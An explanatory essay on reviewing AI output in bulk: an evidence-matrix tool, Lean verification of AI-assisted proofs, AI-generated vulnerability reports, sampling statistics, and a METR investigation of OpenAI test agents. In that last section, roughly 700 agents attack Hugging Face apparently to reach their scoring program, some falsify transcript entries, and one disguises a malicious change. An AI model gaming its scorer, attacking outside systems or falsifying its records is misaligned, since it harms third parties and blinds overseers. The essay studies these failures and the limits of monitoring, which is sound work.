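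The user can then compare several claims in a matrix based on ACH. Each row is a piece of evidence or another part of an argument, and the model marks whether it supports or opposes each claim. Rows that distinguish between the claims come first. Unlike ACH, the matrix keeps supporting evidence in view. The user can open the source passage behind a row, change the model's marking, or set the row aside to see how the comparison changes. The model can suggest changes to the argument, but they take effect only if the user accepts them.

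Vink and colleagues illustrate the system with a question about a redesigned cancer drug. The model found sixteen items for the claim that the drug improves patients' outcomes and four against it. Twelve of the sixteen came from four studies in mice. A large trial in patients had found no added benefit, and tumours responded in 27.7 per cent of those who received the new combination, compared with 36.0 per cent of those on the existing treatment alone. Counting items would have supported the wrong claim by four to one. Colouring the items by source made the reliance on a few mouse studies visible, and the same display could show the officer that her nine favourable reports came from one reading of the payment records.

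This example shows what the system can do when its users already know what to look for. To learn how others would respond, Vink and colleagues interviewed a data analyst, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist. Each watched a guided demonstration in a session of about an hour and explained how it compared with their own work.

Such interviews can reveal what a design leaves out. The lawyer said that a Supreme Court ruling carries more weight than rulings from lower courts, which a count of supporting items would miss. The immunologist wanted to know whether other scientists had reviewed a paper. The data analyst worried about handing over work that also helped them learn what the documents said. But interviews with four people recruited through the designers' professional networks cannot show whether the system improves judgment. The study did not compare the system with another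 method, and Vink and colleagues warn that an explicit argument is not necessarily correct.

### A correct matrix or a tidy table of errors

The finished matrix a model gives the officer may summarize the file accurately or contain the model's own mistakes, and the two can look the same. Suppose the warehouse logs record deliveries for eleven of the fourteen payments, but the model misreads them as covering all fourteen. It writes "warehouse logs show deliveries", gives the row plausible probabilities and multiplies them correctly. The conclusion follows from the table even though the row is false.

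A program can verify the arithmetic and confirm that each quotation appears in its source. It is much harder to check whether the model understood the passage, whether 0.10 is a fair probability, whether two rows depend on the same document, and whether the model left out something important. Omissions are hard to spot because the matrix doesn't show pages that the model never entered as rows. Asking another model to review the table helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

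The officer could estimate the overall error rate by checking a random sample of cells. With one row per page and three hypotheses, her matrix would have 1,200 cells. If she checked 60 at random and found no mistakes, she could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the cells were wrong. There could still be almost 60 errors, and one may be enough to change her decision, as the figure for forged delivery records was in her own small matrix. She would therefore do better to start with the cells that could change her decision and check them against the original documents.

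None of these tests compared a model's completed matrix with a known correct one. Researchers could do this by scattering the percentages from the four-tribe problem through several hundred pages of reports, along with duplicates and a few forged documents. They would then score separately whether the model found the relevant facts, recognised the duplicates, rated the evidence properly and reached the right probabilities. A model that failed only at the ratings could still save the officer days of reading, but one that missed the duplicates could present nine copies of the same mistake as independent evidence for approving the payments.

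## Cases of people reviewing AI output in bulk

Some reviewers in 2026 received far more than the compliance officer's four hundred pages. Mathematicians received a proof of 17 million lines, software maintainers thousands of reports of security flaws, and three investigators more than a thousand records of what AI agents had done, many of them each longer than ten novels. A computer could check every step of the proof and part of each flaw report, but it could not determine why the agents acted as they did.

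### Mathematical proofs

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively against the basic rules of logic. Checking takes so many steps that people leave it to computers. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each one.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the prime numbers that dates from 1859. He had worked with the company's model Claude. As Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the release consisted of a four-page note and the Lean code, without a paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day later, the developers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the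 proof was correct.

They did not have to read 17 million lines to do this. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, points out that their checks answer four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the checks:

- Does the formal statement match the theorem people have in mind? The code used Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, which Lean experts and number theorists had already examined.
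- Does the code compile? Dozens of researchers compiled it separately and obtained identical proof files.
- Does it prove that statement and not a different one? The reviewers wrote the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, then used two tools to compare it with the theorem in the code.
- Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through? Several other checking programs examined the proof too.

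Computers do most of this, but someone who understands the mathematics must answer the first question. Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A careless Lean version lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. That version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement.

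An expert can spot this mistake in two lines of code, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom Math used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of an important type of mathematical structure. According to Xena, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's code had proved it.

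The checker may also have verified less than a reader assumes. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper concerned Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was Corollary 5.4 of the paper, and OpenAI had never said otherwise. A program that confirms every payment has a matching invoice could mislead the officer in the same way, because matching invoices don't rule out fraud.

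Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, add that a valid Lean proof does not show that the accompanying written proof is valid, because an AI system that translates an argument into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, did not correspond to the written one. The theorem can still be true, but anyone who wants to learn from the written proof must check its reasoning separately.

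Checkers can fail too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. It was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that nanoda, a separately written checker, also accepted it because the copy in use was a week old and still had a different bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its designers had copied that part of the kernel's method, so its approval would not have been independent evidence.

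The reviewers of the Riemann proof had better protection. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their announcement, which lists Lean's kernel, several checkers that outsiders had written in different programming languages, and two checkers formally proven unable to accept a false proof.

No checker can decide who deserves credit or whether a result matters. OpenAI listed only "OpenAI" as the author of its October papers, a choice that Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) calls highly unusual. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof raised questions about the unpublished research of outside mathematicians. Understanding a proof also takes longer than checking it. James Maynard, a Fields Medalist, said that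 mathematicians would need time to understand the ideas in the Riemann proof.

Some mathematicians also worry about the pace. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but warn that a poor one would probably do lasting damage. For example, thousands of later proofs could come to rely on definitions that nobody has read.

### Reports of software flaws

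If a report about a security flaw includes an input that is supposed to crash a program, anyone can check by running the program with that input. But only someone who knows the software can judge whether an attacker could exploit the crash, whether the flaw is already known, and how to fix it safely. In open-source software, whose code anyone may read and use, that work falls to the project's maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

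Anthropic uses Claude to search open-source software for flaws, and outside security firms review some of the results. Anthropic publishes the totals:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude produced | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that the firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,862 |
| Reported directly by Anthropic, possibly with false positives | 3,225 |

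Few of these reports have led to a recorded fix. The security firm VulnCheck counted 202 fixed flaws across 113 projects in Anthropic's public ledger. That is about 4 per cent of the 5,087 reports in the table, although the two counts may come from different dates. In May, maintainers had received 1,596 reports and fixed 97, or 6 per cent, according to Anthropic figures quoted in Openwall (2026). If the figures are comparable, reports have more than tripled since then, while fixes have roughly doubled.

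Some of the 96 per cent are recent reports, and some may describe real flaws that nobody has had time to fix, so the figure is not an error rate. VulnCheck says that companies' security teams and open-source projects are overwhelmed with reports. Anthropic said human review is the step that limits how fast it can report flaws. The reports it sends directly to maintainers may still contain false positives, which leaves maintainers to do some of the review.

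The firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but this figure is a poor measure of how useful the reports are. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix. If ten reports describe one real flaw, all ten count as correct, although the maintainer needs only one. In November Anthropic lowered its published totals after discovering that many reported findings duplicated its other findings.

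VulnCheck had questioned an earlier figure of 91.4 per cent because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed flaws. Since duplicates count as correct, the figure and the ledger counts could both be accurate. VulnCheck also cites curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainer received five findings, of which three were false, one was a harmless bug and one was a real vulnerability. Five findings from one project cannot establish an overall error rate, but they show how much sorting a maintainer may have to do for one fix.

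The 94.2 per cent also covers only the candidates that the firms reviewed, a sixth of the total. If Anthropic sent them the most promising candidates first, the rate among the remaining 31,590 is probably lower.

The ledger offers some protection against selected evidence. Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the details of a finding, before it notifies the project. Once the details are public, anyone can repeat the calculation to check whether the details have changed. Anthropic never removes a hash, so it cannot quietly drop a finding that turns out to be embarrassing. If the finance manager had published a hash for each of his fifty reports as he generated it, the officer would have known that forty were missing. But the ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so it does not show how the company chose them from the candidates.

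### What a random sample can rule out

A reviewer who cannot read everything can check a random sample. Suppose an AI system has processed 10,000 payments, and the officer checks 300 at random and finds no faults. If 1 per cent of the payments were faulty, the probability of this result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

or about 5 per cent. She can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the fault rate is below 1 per cent. A handy approximation is that the limit is 3 divided by the number of items checked. Here it still allows up to about 100 faulty payments.

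Random samples are good for estimating how common something is. If reviewers drew 300 of Anthropic's unreviewed candidates at random and confirmed half as real flaws, they could estimate the share of real flaws among all 31,590 to within about 6 percentage points. Random selection would also prevent the estimate from being inflated by someone sending them the best candidates.

Samples often miss rare faults. If only one of the 10,000 payments is fraudulent, a sample of 300 has a 3 per cent chance of including it. The officer would have to check 9,500 payments for a 95 per cent chance. The fault rate also counts a misspelled name and a stolen million dollars as one fault each, so it can be low even when the losses are large. She would do better to check every payment above a certain size and take a random sample of the rest.

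Deliberately hidden faults cause a further problem, because the calculation assumes that she recognises a fault when she sees one. If she notices only a fraction d of the faulty items she checks, the limit becomes

highest likely fault rate ≈ 3 / (number checked × d)

With 300 items and d = 0.2, the limit rises from 1 to 5 per cent, or 500 faulty payments. A forger tries to make d as small as possible, and the officer usually does not know how small it is. A larger sample would not help if she could not recognise the forgeries at all.

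### METR's investigation of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated through a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI agreed the questions with them in advance and could remove non-public information from their report.

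The investigators first had to find out whether they had the relevant records. OpenAI had initially searched for signs of the attack and given them about 285 transcripts, which record individual agents' actions and written reasoning. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and estimated that the transcripts contained about 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

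OpenAI then used a simpler rule, selecting any agent whose transcript mentioned the board's location, and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators drew another 100 messages and this time traced 99 to an agent in their collection, although they found the exact action that produced the message in only 93 cases. With one failure in 100, the true failure rate could be as high as almost 5 per cent, so agents outside the collection could still have written about 3,000 of the board's 63,000 ordinary messages.

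No one could read 1,300 such transcripts in the time available, so the investigators first had a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, search them for twelve topics, such as attempts to deceive people or to warn them about the attack. For each topic, the model listed the relevant passages in every transcript and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, then wrote summaries. The investigators read some of the original passages themselves.

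The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read much of the work on some topics. They found several errors in what they did read. One analyst had left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

Facts were easier to check than interpretations. OpenAI supplied the exact times of 20 actions, which showed that the investigators' estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. The investigators had no such standard for judging whether an agent had been deceptive. In one case, an agent described a malicious software change in innocent-sounding terms, and the AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst's review suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too serious, but both analysts used the same model, so the review was weak protection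 against a shared bias.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also under suspicion, because about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of it. METR did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had.

The results also depended on how the investigators worded a search. With a narrow definition, about 20 per cent of agents showed an interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier, looser definitions had given about 50 per cent.

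In at least 96 transcripts, an agent falsified an entry, so that the record showed a different command or result from the real one. A general search for deception had missed these entries. The investigators added a specific search only after they came across some examples, and that search also missed cases they already knew about. Every false entry they found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler ones, which neither a search nor a random sample is likely to reveal.

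### Rival explanations of the agents' motives

The investigators considered several reasons why agents might have joined the attack. An AI analyst read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and marked every motive it found.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the program that scored their tasks | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
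| Gaining shared resources or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the software that their task required them to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts barely help distinguish between the two leading explanations, because at least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both motives. Heuer saw this same weakness in supporting evidence. The analyst also chose a main motive for each agent, which was understanding the scoring for about 60 per cent and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 per cent.

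Many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution. This fact is more diagnostic, because an agent that believed this would have little reason to steal a solution but good reason to learn how to fool the scorer. METR concluded that information about the scoring was the more important motive. It acknowledged that the categories overlapped, since an agent might want records of earlier attempts to learn about the scoring. It also acknowledged that nobody had checked the analyst's classifications in detail.

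The 100 agents were not a random sample either. They joined when the attack was already growing quickly, so the agents that started it may have had different motives. The evidence was also mainly the agents' own written reasons, which may not include every cause. For example, an OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in some situations. This could explain why they followed requests on the board, but an agent might never mention it in its reasoning. The investigation did not cover training, so METR left the question open.

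### Reviews without a comparison group

A single case is enough to show that something is possible. The false Collatz disproof shows that two separately written checkers can accept the same invalid proof, and METR's first 285 transcripts show that a reasonable keyword search can miss most of the relevant records.

These cases cannot show that one way of reviewing works better than another, because no second group reviewed the same material differently. METR believed that people with enough time would have made fewer errors than its AI analysts, and that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI. Both claims are plausible, but METR tested neither. METR's understanding improved greatly between visits, but by then its investigators had more time, better tools and more transcripts, so the improvement cannot be credited to the transcripts alone.

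A second team would help to estimate how many deceptive acts the first had missed, even without an answer key. Suppose one team finds 40 deceptive acts in the transcripts and another finds 30, of which 20 are the same. The first team has found two-thirds of the acts the second team found. If it also found two-thirds of all the acts, there are about 60 in total. The teams found 50 between them, so about 10 remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the teams miss acts independently. If both used GPT-5.6 Sol as their first reader, they would tend to miss the same acts, and the true total could be much higher than 60.
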